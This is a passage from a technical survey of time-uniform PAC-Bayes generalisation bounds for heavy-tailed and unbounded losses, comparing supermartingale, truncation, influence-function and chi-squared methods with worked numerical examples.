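Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses through Supermartingales*, used Ville's inequality to obtain two-sided bounds without an exponential moment. Their starting point is a general martingale. For each h, let X₁(h), X₂(h), … be increments with Eᵢ₋₁[Xᵢ(h)] = 0, where Eᵢ₋₁ is the expectation given everything observed before step i. Write Gₙ(h) for the sum of the first n increments, Aₙ(h) for the sum of their squares, and Tₙ(h) for the sum of the conditional expectations Eᵢ₋₁[Xᵢ(h)²]. Bercu and Touati had shown in 2008 that, for every real t,

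exp(tGₙ(h) − (t²/2)(Aₙ(h) + Tₙ(h)))

is a supermartingale. As in the two-sided bound of Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, the observed squares offset large losses. A single increment x contributes tx − t²x²/2 to the part of the exponent that the data determine, and this is never more than 1/2, however large x is.

The proof needs only the inequality

exp(x − x²/2) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2,

which holds for all real x. (The logarithm of the right side minus that of the left is zero at x = 0, falls before it and rises after it.) Substituting tXᵢ(h) for x and taking the conditional expectation removes the linear term, because the increment has mean zero. What remains is 1 + t²Eᵢ₋₁[Xᵢ(h)²]/2, which is at most exp(t²Eᵢ₋₁[Xᵢ(h)²]/2). The term in Tₙ(h) cancels this factor.

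Haddouche and Guedj next average the process over the prior. Because P does not depend on the data, the average is again a supermartingale. Applying Ville's inequality once with t and once with −t gives their main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all n and all Q,

|Gₙ(Q)| ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ))/t + (t/2)(Aₙ(Q) + Tₙ(Q)),

where Q in place of h means an average over Q. The increments may be unbounded, and the data may depend on one another in any way.

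### Independent data and the term nobody can compute

For independent samples and a nonnegative loss, Haddouche and Guedj take the increments to be ℓ(h,Zᵢ) − R(h). The sum of the two variance terms is then at most the sum of squared losses plus nM(h), where M(h) is again the expected squared loss. Hence, for all n and Q,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ))/(tn) + (t/2)(M̂(Q) + M(Q)),

where M̂(Q) is the mean squared loss on the sample, averaged over Q. The user can compute everything on the right except M(Q). Replacing M(Q) and M̂(Q) with the average of K(h)² over Q gives a bound for losses with a hypothesis-dependent range.

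For the squared loss (h − z)², M(h) is the expectation of (h − z)⁴, so the data need a finite fourth moment. Haddouche and Guedj use this loss as an example but say that a finite variance suffices if the means and variances of the posteriors are bounded. A finite variance would be enough for the absolute loss |h − z|.

They also turn the computable part into a training objective, choosing Q to minimise the average of ℓ + tℓ²/2 over the sample and over Q, plus KL(Q‖P)/(tn). With t = 0.05, a loss of 1 counts as 1.025, while a loss of 1,000 counts as 26,000. Minimising this objective therefore strongly discourages hypotheses with very large training losses. But the objective omits M(Q), so large losses absent from the sample don't affect it.

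For fixed t, the bound does not converge to the true risk, because the tail term approaches tM(Q), which is 0.05 in this example if M(Q) = 1. The earlier repair, λ = √n, corresponds to t = 1/√n, but each n would then have its own supermartingale, so the guarantee would cover only one sample size. Haddouche and Guedj compare a fixed t to a fixed step size in stochastic gradient descent, and suggest that a learner who wants a guarantee that holds at all times should keep t fixed.

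### One recipe for many losses

Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, worked on the same idea concurrently and reduced it to a single theorem. Suppose that, for each h, exp Uₙ(h) never exceeds some supermartingale that starts at 1 or less. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n and Q,

E_{h∼Q}[Uₙ(h)] ≤ B.

To apply the theorem to a particular loss, let Xᵢ be the conditional expectation of the loss at step i minus the observed loss. One looks for an aᵢ such that exp(tXᵢ − aᵢ) has conditional expectation at most 1. Uₙ(h) is the sum of tXᵢ − aᵢ over the observations. The table lists several choices, omitting h from the notation.

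| Assumption on the loss | Amount aᵢ subtracted at step i |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and C | t²C²/8 |
| Sub-Gaussian with proxy σ² | t²σ²/2 |
| Between 0 and C, with t ≤ 1/C | (e − 2)t²Eᵢ₋₁[Xᵢ²] |
| Between 0 and C, with t < 1/C | (−ln(1 − tC) − tC)ℓ(h,Zᵢ)²/C² |
| Nonnegative, finite second moment | t²Eᵢ₋₁[ℓ(h,Zᵢ)²]/2 |
| Finite second moment | t²(Xᵢ² + 2Eᵢ₋₁[Xᵢ²])/6 |

The term with the factor e − 2 comes from Seldin and co-authors, who already had PAC-Bayes bounds for martingales in 2012. Their bounds required increments below a known constant C and t no larger than 1/C. With C = 1,000, n = 10,000 and B ≈ 23, the limit on t alone makes the complexity term at least 2.3, even if the variance is 1. Their original bound also used a union bound over sample sizes, which raises the term to 4.2. With a second moment of 1 and no limit on t, the width is 0.068.

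The quantity with the logarithm contains only observed losses and the range C, so computing it doesn't require knowing any moments. But it has the same restriction on t. A fully computable tail term therefore requires returning to a fixed range.

The bound in the last line of the table improves on the constants of Haddouche and Guedj. If the observed mean square and the true second moment are both 1, the width of the upper limit at the best t falls from 0.096 to 0.068, the same as with the simpler one-sided process for nonnegative losses. Even if every observed loss were zero, the width would be 0.055, because two thirds of the tail term comes from the unknown second moment.

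Betting also explains why some knowledge of the tail is necessary. For losses in [0,1], Jang and co-authors built a PAC-Bayes bound from the wealth of a gambler who multiplies his capital by 1 + s(R(h) − ℓ(h,Zᵢ)) at each step, choosing the stake s from past results. His wealth can come close to that of the best constant stake, and the gap adds about 5.7 to B at n = 10,000. Positive stakes, which win when losses are low, give upper bounds on the risk. If the loss is unbounded, a single very large loss can leave a gambler with a positive stake in debt, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. The exponential process avoids debt, because a very large loss only multiplies his wealth by a number close to zero. But to keep the game fair or unfavourable, he must pay an amount at each step that depends on the second moment.

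### Making the width shrink

A single supermartingale can use a different weight tᵢ at each step, as long as the analyst sets tᵢ before seeing Zᵢ. For a sub-Gaussian loss whose conditional risk stays constant, this gives

R(Q) ≤ (Σᵢ tᵢ E_{h∼Q}[ℓ(h,Zᵢ)] + B + (σ²/2)Σᵢ tᵢ²)/Σᵢ tᵢ.

The penalty goes to zero if the sum of the weights grows fast enough relative to the sum of their squares. Chugg and colleagues suggest weights close to 1/√(i ln i), for which the width shrinks like √(ln n/n), up to iterated logarithms. A drawback is that the empirical risk becomes a weighted average in which early losses count most. With weights proportional to 1/√i, the first observation counts a hundred times as much as the ten-thousandth.

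Doubling epochs avoid the weighted average by using one fixed t for sample size 1, another for sizes 2 to 3, another for 4 to 7, and so on, with δ divided among the epochs. If epoch k, counted from 1, receives 6δ/(π²k²), the extra term is only of order ln ln n. The width then shrinks like √(ln ln n/n), which matches the law of the iterated logarithm. The method also works when the conditional risk changes over time. However, the weights in Chugg and colleagues' version do not depend on the divergence, so KL(Q‖P) enters the width linearly instead of under a square root.

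A third method averages the supermartingale over t with Gaussian weights of variance β, as Kuzborskij and Szepesvári did. For σ = 1, the resulting width is

√(2(n + 1/β)(B + ½ ln(1 + βn)))/n.

Chugg and colleagues print a smaller width, which omits the factor of 2 and has ln(1 + βn) instead of ½ ln(1 + βn). That formula cannot be right for very small δ. For a single hypothesis whose loss is 0 or 2 with equal probability, with n = 10,000, β = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the probability of exceeding the printed limit is about 70 times δ.

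The table compares the methods for σ = 1, a divergence of 20 and δ = 0.05. All rows except the last assume that the analyst guessed the divergence correctly when setting the weights.

| Method | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid only at the given n | 0.214 | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| One fixed t, best for n = 10,000 | 0.373 | 0.068 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
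| Union bound over all n | 0.271 | 0.091 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Weights proportional to 1/√i | 0.303 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Doubling epochs | 0.240 | 0.076 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Gaussian mixture, β = 1 | 0.230 | 0.074 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

With doubling epochs or the mixture, validity at every sample size costs about 10 to 15 per cent in width. The same widths hold for a nonnegative loss with a second moment of 1, since its process has the same form. (For the mixture, the analyst then keeps only the positive values of t and doubles their weight.)

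The kl form, by contrast, applies a curved function to the empirical risk and doesn't split into a sum over observations. Chugg and colleagues handle it with reverse submartingales, which run backwards in time and have their own version of Ville's inequality. Their approach requires independent samples and a loss in [0,1]. The bound is also slightly looser. At zero training error and n = 10,000, the upper limit in the running example rises from 0.0028 to 0.0041.

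### Dependent data and changing priors

When observations depend on one another, these theorems bound the average of the conditional risks Eᵢ₋₁[ℓ(h,Zᵢ)] over the steps already taken. For example, a bank that tests a fraud detector against adapting criminals can bound the detector's average expected loss so far, but this tells the bank about future losses only if the conditional risk is stable.

The moment condition also becomes conditional on past data. To use a constant M, a bank must know that the second moment stays below M after every possible history. A limit on the long-run second moment is not enough, because financial losses are much more volatile after a crash than on average. Chugg and colleagues warn that although their theorems allow any dependence in the data, the bounds may be meaningless for badly behaved data or losses.

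Dependence on the past can also be useful, because it lets the prior improve as data arrive. In online learning, the learner chooses a prior Pᵢ from the data before step i and a posterior Qᵢ for that step. Haddouche and Guedj prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n and all sequences of posteriors,

Σᵢ E_{h∼Qᵢ}[Eᵢ₋₁[ℓ(h,Zᵢ)]] ≤ Σᵢ E_{h∼Qᵢ}[ℓ(h,Zᵢ)] + (Σᵢ KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ) + ln(1/δ))/t + (t/2)Σᵢ E_{h∼Qᵢ}[Xᵢ(h)² + Eᵢ₋₁[Xᵢ(h)²]].

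The proof treats the whole sequence of hypotheses h₁, …, hₙ as one hypothesis, with the product of the priors as its prior. Each prior Pᵢ may depend on earlier data but not on Zᵢ, so it is fixed given the past, and the expectations over Pᵢ and Zᵢ can be swapped. An earlier theorem by Haddouche and Guedj required a bounded loss and covered one sample size and one sequence of posteriors. The new theorem covers all sequences of posteriors, so a learner can restrict them to a convenient family, such as Gaussians, and optimise within it.

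The bound includes a divergence term for every round. If both variance terms are 1 and the divergence is 0.01 in each round, the average penalty per round stays above 0.2 however long the learning lasts. The average penalty can go to zero only if the posteriors approach the priors over time. The divergence is zero for a learner that always uses its current prior as its posterior.

Chugg and colleagues propose replacing the prior only occasionally, which adds ln((k + 1)(k + 2)) to B after k changes. As stated, their theorem also counts losses from before the change. An analyst could then search the past losses for the luckiest hypothesis and put both the new prior and the posterior on it. The divergence would be zero, so the bound would not correct for the search. The argument works if the sums restart at each change, so that they include only later losses.

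### Bandits with unbounded rewards

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of k actions and sees only the reward of the action it chose. Its policy depends on earlier rewards, so the data are not independent. Haddouche and Guedj assume that each action's squared reward has expectation at most M, and that the policy gives every action a probability of at least ε. They divide each observed reward by the probability of the chosen action, which makes the estimates unbiased. Let Δ(Q) be the regret, the expected reward lost by drawing actions from Q instead of always taking the best one, and let Δ̂(Q) be its estimate. For one fixed n, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q,

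|Δ(Q) − Δ̂(Q)| ≤ 2√(M(1 + 2k/δ)(ln k + ln(4/δ))/(nε)).

(The printed theorem omits the M that its proof yields.) The 1/δ appears inside the root because Haddouche and Guedj bound the observed squares with Markov's inequality, an approach they call "naive". With ten actions, M = 1, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the width is 4.6, which is useless because a second moment of 1 already limits the regret to 2. Seldin and co-authors, who assumed bounded rewards, have e − 2 in place of 1 + 2k/δ, which would give a width of 0.20. Their bound also holds for all n, whereas extending the new bound to all n with a union bound would ruin its rate. Haddouche and Guedj leave a better treatment of the observed squares as an open question.

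### Moments below the second

For unbounded losses, every two-sided bound in this section is infinitely wide if the second moment is infinite. Chugg and colleagues therefore ask whether a time-uniform PAC-Bayes bound can be proved assuming only a finite p-th moment, for some p between 1 and 2. Wang and Ramdas had constructed supermartingales for such losses, but these give no explicit formula for the risk.

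For upper limits on the risk of a nonnegative loss, the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + xᵖ/p already provides an answer. It shows that aᵢ = tᵖEᵢ₋₁[ℓ(h,Zᵢ)ᵖ]/p is enough to obtain a supermartingale. If M_p(h) is an upper limit on the conditional p-th moment and the conditional risk is constant, the recipe gives, for all n and Q,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + B/(tn) + (tᵖ⁻¹/p)E_{h∼Q}[M_p(h)].

In the earlier Pareto example with tail index 2 and p = 1.5, doubling epochs would increase the width from 0.337 to about 0.36.

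A two-sided bound follows the pattern of Bercu and Touati. For 1 < p ≤ 2 and every real x,

exp(x − |x|ᵖ/p) ≤ 1 + x + |x|ᵖ/p.

For negative x, this follows from the one-sided inequality. For x between 0 and 1, it follows from ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x²/2, and for x > 1, the left side is at most √e while the right side exceeds 2. Subtracting tᵖ(|Xᵢ|ᵖ + Eᵢ₋₁[|Xᵢ|ᵖ])/p therefore gives a supermartingale for t > 0. Subtracting the same amount also gives a supermartingale when −t replaces t in the exponent.

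Eshima and colleagues prove a similar result under a p-th moment condition, but it is one-sided and requires independent data and a fixed sample size.

The user still has to know an upper bound on M_p(h), and p cannot be taken to 1. As p approaches 1 with t fixed, the exact p-th moment approaches the risk, so the bound has R(Q) on both sides and becomes vacuous.

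## Truncated losses, weak moment assumptions and other divergences

The moment bounds above use the plain average of the training losses. Other methods shrink large losses before averaging, so that one extreme observation has little effect on the estimate, and then add a term to account for the amount removed. Others keep the plain average but replace the KL divergence with another divergence. These methods give two-sided bounds for losses with finite variance, but the bounds widen much faster as δ shrinks.

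### Alquier's truncation

In his doctoral thesis of 2006, Pierre Alquier split the loss at a level a:

ℓ = min(ℓ,a) + (ℓ − a)₊,

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The first part lies between 0 and a, so any theorem for bounded losses covers it. The expectation of the second part is a tail integral,

E_Z[(ℓ(h,Z) − a)₊] = ∫ₐ^∞ P(ℓ(h,Z) > t) dt,

which the analyst bounds by an assumption on the tail. If the expected p-th power of the loss is at most M_p, the integral is at most k_p·M_p/a^{p−1}, with k_p = (p − 1)^{p−1}/pᵖ. For p = 2 this is M/(4a), because x − a never exceeds x²/(4a).

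The result depends heavily on which bounded-loss theorem the analyst chooses. With the basic bound, the range a costs a√(B/(2n)), and even the best a leaves a width of √M·(B/(2n))^{1/4}. That is 0.184 in the running example (n = 10,000, a divergence of 20, δ = 0.05) with M = 1, and halving it takes 16 times as many samples. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use a bound in which the range is divided by n instead of √n. For a loss between 0 and a, and for all γ > 1 at once, it reads

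R(Q) ≤ γ ln(γ/(γ − 1))·R̂(Q) + au, with u = γ(KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ/δ))/n,

where ξ is of order √n. (A second free constant, omitted here, makes the bound as tight as the kl form.) Adding the tail term and choosing the best a gives

R(Q) ≤ γ ln(γ/(γ − 1))·R̂ₐ(Q) + M_p^{1/p}·u^{(p−1)/p},

where R̂ₐ is the average of the truncated training losses. The last term shrinks like n^{−(p−1)/p}, which is 1/√n for p = 2 and approaches 1/n as p grows. Alquier had set a = √n, which gives only 1/√n for every p above 2. The best a depends on the divergence, so Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues divide the possible divergences into bins, as they did for light tails. This adds about a tenth of the divergence plus 5.6 to the complexity term.

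Aminian's *Generalization Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses* obtains the same rate for p up to 2 and applies the bounds to the Gibbs posterior and noisy iterative learning algorithms.

The rate n^{−(p−1)/p} describes only the last term of the truncation bound. The factor in front of the training loss is about 1 + 1/(2γ) for large γ, so it approaches 1 only if γ grows, which also increases u. If the training loss stays above zero, the best choice of γ makes the gap between R(Q) and R̂ₐ(Q) shrink like n^{−(p−1)/(2p−1)}. For p = 2 that is n^{−1/3}, slower than the 1/√n of the one-sided bound for nonnegative losses, which does not truncate the losses.

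The table compares the two methods in the running example, with M_p = 1. It assumes that the analyst set a and λ to their best values in advance, and that no training loss exceeded a. For p above 2, the one-sided bound uses only the second moment, which is then also at most 1.

| Finite moment p | Truncation, training loss 0 | Truncation, training loss 0.1 | One-sided bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.141 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
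| 2 | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.068 |

Truncation tightens the bound for predictors that fit the sample almost perfectly, and for losses with finite moments of order p well above 2. At p = 2 and a training loss of 0.1, it loosens the bound.

The tail term needs a moment bound only on average over the posterior, which occasionally helps. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues consider the squared loss (h − z)² for data in an interval of length 1 whose position is unknown. The loss is unbounded over all h, but a learner that returns the sample mean never has a loss above 1, so the 1/n rate applies. (With a continuous prior, the learner would have to add a little noise to the mean to keep the divergence finite.) They concede that anyone who knows this much about the data and algorithm could often bound the risk directly.

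### Setting large losses to zero

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also replace every loss above a with zero instead of a. This lowers the training term, but the tail term must now cover the whole of each large loss and not only the excess above a. Its expectation is

E_Z[ℓ·1{ℓ > a}] = a·P(ℓ > a) + ∫ₐ^∞ P(ℓ > t) dt.

Their proof omits the first term on the right, as does the thesis that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues published later in 2024. If the loss is either zero or slightly above a, for example, the remaining integral is almost zero, while the expectation is about a·P(ℓ > a).

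The printed tail term is M_p/((p − 1)a^{p−1}), but the correct one is at most M_p/a^{p−1}. The two agree at p = 2, and the printed term is larger than necessary for p below 2. For p above 2 it is too small, and the penalty after optimising a needs an extra factor of (p − 1)^{1/p}, which is 1.26 at p = 3 and never exceeds 1.33. This correction doesn't change the rate.

Even with the correct constant, zeroing makes the tail term at p = 2 four times as large as with min(ℓ,a), which doubles the penalty. Alquier's thesis contains another truncated loss that keeps the smaller constant. For p = 2 it is (ℓ − ℓ²/(4a))₊, which rises to a at ℓ = 2a, then falls, and is zero from 4a onwards.

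### Influence functions

Olivier Catoni replaced the sharp cut-off with a smooth one. His influence function ψ is bounded and nondecreasing, and satisfies

−ln(1 − x + x²/2) ≤ ψ(x) ≤ ln(1 + x + x²/2)

for every x. The version of Catoni and Giulini equals x − x³/6 for x between −√2 and √2 and is constant beyond, at ±0.943. With a scale s > 0, the estimate of the risk is

R̂_ψ(h) = (s/n) Σᵢ ψ(ℓ(h,Zᵢ)/s).

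Losses far below the scale s are left almost unchanged, and no loss can add more than 0.943·s/n. If the loss has a finite second moment, the best scale gives an error of at most √(2M ln(1/δ)/n) in either direction for one hypothesis fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The plain average has no such guarantee, since Chebyshev's inequality gives an error bound proportional to 1/√δ.

Holland's *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* turned this estimator into a PAC-Bayes bound. It assumes limits M and M₃ on the second and third moments of every hypothesis, and a limit on R(h) that loosens as n grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

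R(Q) ≤ R̂_ψ(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ½ ln(8πM/δ²) + M + ν − 1)/√n + O(1/n),

where

ν = E_{h∼P}[exp(√n(R(h) − R̂_ψ(h)))]/E_{h∼P}[exp(R(h) − R̂_ψ(h))].

In the running example with M = 1, the known terms add up to 0.246, more than three times the width of the one-sided bound, before adding ν/100. The user can't compute ν because it contains the true risks. Holland warns that ν may grow with n and worsen the rate, and considers this a limitation of the PAC-Bayes framework for heavy tails.

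The difficulty comes from that particular proof. By the left half of the condition on ψ,

exp(−ψ(ℓ/s)) ≤ 1 − ℓ/s + ℓ²/(2s²),

which is the inequality behind the one-sided bound for nonnegative losses, with ψ in the exponent. Setting s = n/λ and taking expectations gives

E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂_ψ(h)))] ≤ exp(λ²M/(2n)).

The right half of the condition gives the same limit for the opposite sign. Change of measure and Markov's inequality then yield, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q,

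|R(Q) − R̂_ψ(Q)| ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ))/λ + λM/(2n).

This bound contains neither a third moment nor ν, and its width at the best λ is 0.069 in the running example. It limits the risk from below as well as from above, because ψ keeps a few huge losses from pushing the estimate far above the risk. They can do this to the plain average, which therefore allows no such lower limit.

The width depends on the raw second moment, which is large when the losses are far from zero, even if they vary little. Holland therefore estimates the mean from part of the sample and subtracts it from the remaining losses. For a single hypothesis whose loss has mean 10,000 and variance 1, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, splitting the sample in half reduces the width from 245 to 12, but the error probabilities now add up to 4δ.

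### The log-sum-exponential estimator

Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, shrink large values in a different way. Like Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, they estimate a new policy's average reward from the weighted records of an old one. The weighted rewards X₁, …, Xₙ can have a very heavy tail. For a scale s, the estimate is

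−s ln((1/n) Σᵢ exp(−Xᵢ/s)).

The estimate approaches the plain average as s goes to infinity. A smaller s reduces the variance but makes the estimate too low. If the (1 + ε)-th moment of the weighted reward is at most M, the estimate's large-n limit is too low by at most M/((1 + ε)s^ε). This follows from the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + xᵖ/p with p = 1 + ε. Setting s = n^{1/(1+ε)} balances this bias against the random error. For a finite set of policies, the regret of the policy with the highest estimate then shrinks like n^{−ε/(1+ε)}. Behnamnia and colleagues suggest PAC-Bayesian analysis as one way to extend the result to infinite sets.

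Their first experiment estimates the mean of a Pareto variable with tail index 1.5 and mean 1, using s = 10 and 10,000 repetitions. With 10 observations, the mean squared error is 1.54 for the plain average and 0.13 for the new estimator. With 10,000 observations, they report 0.84 and 0.053, but these figures are probably wrong. The new estimator's variance should fall in proportion to 1/n, but the printed variances fall far more slowly, in a way that fits a running average over the sample sizes tried so far. Undoing the running average gives errors of about 0.11 for the plain average and 0.028 for the new estimator. Nearly all of the 0.028 is squared bias, which more data can't reduce while s stays at 10. The plain average has infinite variance, so its simulated error depends on how extreme the largest draws were.

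In a second experiment, both policies draw an action x from a Gaussian with variance 0.25, with mean 1 for the old policy and 0.5 for the new one. The reward is exp(αx²), and the experiment is repeated 10,000 times with 1,000 samples each time. The text gives α as 1.4 and 1.6, but the table of results gives 1.1 and 1.4. At α = 1.4, the weighted reward has finite moments only below order 1.43, and the new policy's true expected reward is about 5.9. The mean squared error was 134 for a standard estimator with truncated weights, 0.78 for a recent logarithmic estimator and 0.67 for the log-sum-exponential estimator, whose estimates were on average 0.62 too low.

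They also trained classifiers on logged data made from EMNIST, a set of handwritten character images, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. The log-sum-exponential estimator had the highest accuracy in five of ten settings. Its clearest gains came when estimates of the old policy's probabilities were very noisy. With the same noise, however, every method did worse than the better of the two old policies, which had 88.1 per cent accuracy. With exact probabilities and clean rewards, a competing estimator led by 0.7 percentage points for the better old policy and was almost level for the other.

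In these experiments the extreme values are good outcomes, so shrinking them makes a policy look worse than it is, which is usually a safe error. When the extreme values are losses, shrinking them makes a dangerous predictor look better than it is.

### A disaster in the sample

Suppose one of 10,000 training examples has a very large loss C under every hypothesis in the posterior, and the other losses are small. The table shows how much this example adds to the estimated risk when a = s = 15, roughly the best scale for ψ in the running example.

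| Estimate | C = 1,000 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.1 | 100 |
| Truncation, min(ℓ,15) | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Losses above 15 set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Alquier's other truncated loss | 0 | 0 |
| Influence function ψ | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| Log-sum-exponential | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |

Large values vanish from the exponential sum, as Behnamnia and colleagues say, but the estimator still divides by n, so a very large loss counts about as much as a loss of s.

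All the modified estimates treat a loss of 1,000 the same as a loss of one million. The possible size of extreme losses enters these bounds only through M, which the analyst chose before seeing the data. If the second moment is at most 1, a loss of 1,000 or more has probability at most one in a million per draw, and hence at most 1 per cent in 10,000 draws. An analyst who sees such a loss therefore has good reason to doubt the assumed M, even though the certified limit hardly moves. The plain average would have raised the limit by 0.1. The softened version of the HYPE bound discards the same information, but compensates for it through the known range K(h).

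### The chi-squared divergence

Pierre Alquier and Benjamin Guedj (2018) avoid exponential moments altogether. They write the average over Q as an average over P, weighted by the density ratio, and apply Hölder's inequality. In the simplest case this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|R(Q) − R̂(Q)| ≤ √(1 + χ²(Q‖P))·√(E_{h∼P}[(R(h) − R̂(h))²]).

Here χ²(Q‖P) is the chi-squared divergence, defined so that 1 + χ² is the average of (dQ/dP)² over the prior. Let V be the variance of the loss, averaged over P. The expectation under the last root is V/n on average over samples, so Markov's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q,

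|R(Q) − R̂(Q)| ≤ √(V(1 + χ²(Q‖P))/(nδ)).

The bound is two-sided, uses the plain average, and requires only that the variance, averaged over the prior, be finite. Other exponents in Hölder's inequality give bounds that use other moments.

The price is that 1/δ takes the place of ln(1/δ), and χ² the place of KL. The two divergences obey

KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln(1 + χ²(Q‖P)),

because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. If P and Q are uniform, as in the spam filter example, the two sides are equal. Keeping 20 of 1,000 rules gives a KL divergence of 3.9 and 1 + χ² = 50. A KL divergence of 20 corresponds to 1 + χ² ≈ 485 million. The table shows the resulting widths for n = 10,000, with the variance and the second moment both set to 1.

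| Posterior | δ | Chi-squared bound | One-sided bound with KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule fixed in advance | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| 20 of 1,000 rules | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.037 |
| 20 of 1,000 rules | 0.000001 | 71 | 0.060 |
| KL divergence of 20 | 0.05 | 985 | 0.068 |

The gap is even wider for Gaussians. If P and Q have the same variance and different means, 1 + χ² equals exp(2KL), so χ² is about 2 × 10¹⁷ when the KL divergence is 20. If the variance of Q is at least twice that of P, χ² is infinite but KL is finite.

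Yuki Ohnishi and Jean Honorio (2021) proposed cheaper versions. As Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues restate them, their bounds on R(Q) − R̂(Q) for a loss with variance at most σ² are

√(σ²√(1 + χ²)/(nδ)) and √((χ² + σ⁴/δ²)/(2n)).

Neither formula can hold for all posteriors if only the variance is bounded. Take a million hypotheses with a uniform prior and independent losses. Each loss is zero with probability 1 in 10 billion and 100,000 otherwise, so its variance is 1. With 10,000 samples there are 10 billion draws, and with probability 63 per cent at least one hypothesis has a zero among its losses. Its training average is then about 10 below its risk. A posterior that selects this hypothesis has 1 + χ² = 1,000,000. At δ = 0.05 the two formulas allow gaps of only 1.4 and 7.1, while the bound of Alquier and Guedj allows 45.

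### A variance bound with the KL divergence

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also prove an upper limit that contains the variance, the KL divergence and only the logarithm of 1/δ. They start from the truncation bound for p = 2 and write the second moment as the variance plus the squared risk. The risk then appears on both sides, and solving for it gives

R(Q) ≤ (γ ln(γ/(γ − 1))·R̂(Q) + 2σ√u)/(1 − 2√u),

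provided that 2√u is below 1. Here u is the same expression as before, with the extra terms that pay for the bins. Because of the denominator, the penalty grows with the risk itself.

One step of the proof needs an extra condition. It uses the variance of the loss when both h and Z are random, which equals the average variance of the loss for each hypothesis plus the variance of R(h) over Q. The proof replaces this total with σ², which bounds only the first term. The step is sound if all hypotheses in Q have nearly the same risk. Otherwise, the variance of R(h) has to be added to σ².

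They compare their theorem with the chi-squared bounds by plotting the limits for n = 10,000, χ² = 200, δ = 0.025, σ² = 1 and an average training loss of 0.025, varying n, χ², δ or the training loss one at a time. They set γ = e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 and replace KL with ln(1 + χ²) ≈ 5.3, the largest value that χ² = 200 allows. The table gives the limits at these settings and with the training loss changed to 1. The last row is the one-sided second-moment bound, solved for the risk in the same way and including the conjugate method's penalty for choosing λ afterwards.

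| Bound | Training loss 0.025 | Training loss 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alquier and Guedj | 0.92 | 1.90 |
| Ohnishi and Honorio, first formula | 0.26 | 1.24 |
| Ohnishi and Honorio, second formula | 0.33 | 1.30 |
| Variance bound with KL | 0.17 | 1.91 |
| One-sided second-moment bound | 0.09 | 1.09 |

At the plotted settings, the new theorem gives the lowest limit of the four that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues compare. This advantage depends on the training loss being small, because γ multiplies that loss by 1.58. At a training loss of 1, the theorem is no better than Alquier and Guedj's bound, although a larger γ would lower its limit to about 1.62. The one-sided bound has no such factor and is tighter in both columns. It makes the same assumption about equal risks and, like the variance bound but unlike Alquier and Guedj's, gives no lower limit on the risk.

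### Comparing the probabilities of one event

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, change measure for a single event, such as "the risk exceeds the training loss by more than η". Let q be the probability of the event when the hypothesis is drawn independently of the sample, and p its probability when the algorithm has chosen the hypothesis using the sample. Recording only whether the event occurred discards information, and discarding information never increases a divergence. The divergence between two biased coins with probabilities p and q is therefore at most the divergence D between the two joint distributions of sample and hypothesis. For KL this reads kl(p‖q) ≤ D, and for chi-squared it implies

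p ≤ q + √(q(1 − q)χ²).

The same step works for many other divergences. It recovers the best known inequalities for KL and chi-squared, and improves on those for others, such as the Hellinger distance. Liu and colleagues prove that no better limit on p follows from q and the divergence alone. The resulting guarantees hold for one fixed algorithm and one hypothesis drawn from its posterior, not for all posteriors at once.

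Their generalisation bounds assume a sub-Gaussian loss, so a large chi-squared divergence no longer makes the bound very loose. When ln χ² = 20, ln(1/q) = 26 is enough to make p at most 0.05, which gives η = 0.073 for σ = 1 and n = 10,000. When the KL divergence is 20, ln(1/q) has to be 404, and η rises to 0.28. Here D is an average over samples, so the average KL can be moderate even if the algorithm overfits badly on a few of them. A standard PAC-Bayes bound avoids this by using the divergence for the observed sample.

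With only a finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives q ≤ σ²/(nη²), so making q tiny requires a very large η. At χ² = e²⁰ and σ = 1, the chi-squared inequality then requires an η of about 4,400. This large η comes from combining the chi-squared divergence with a polynomial tail.

For a posterior whose density relative to the prior never exceeds a known number, a new inequality of Liu and colleagues is more economical. It uses the hockey-stick divergence E_γ, the average amount by which the density ratio exceeds a threshold γ, and states that

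p ≤ γq + E_γ.

If the algorithm always keeps 20 of 1,000 rules and draws one at random, the density ratio relative to the uniform prior never exceeds 50, so E₅₀ = 0 and p ≤ 50q. Chebyshev's inequality then gives η = 0.32 at δ = 0.05, the same width as Alquier and Guedj's bound.

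## What no bound can promise about disasters absent from the sample

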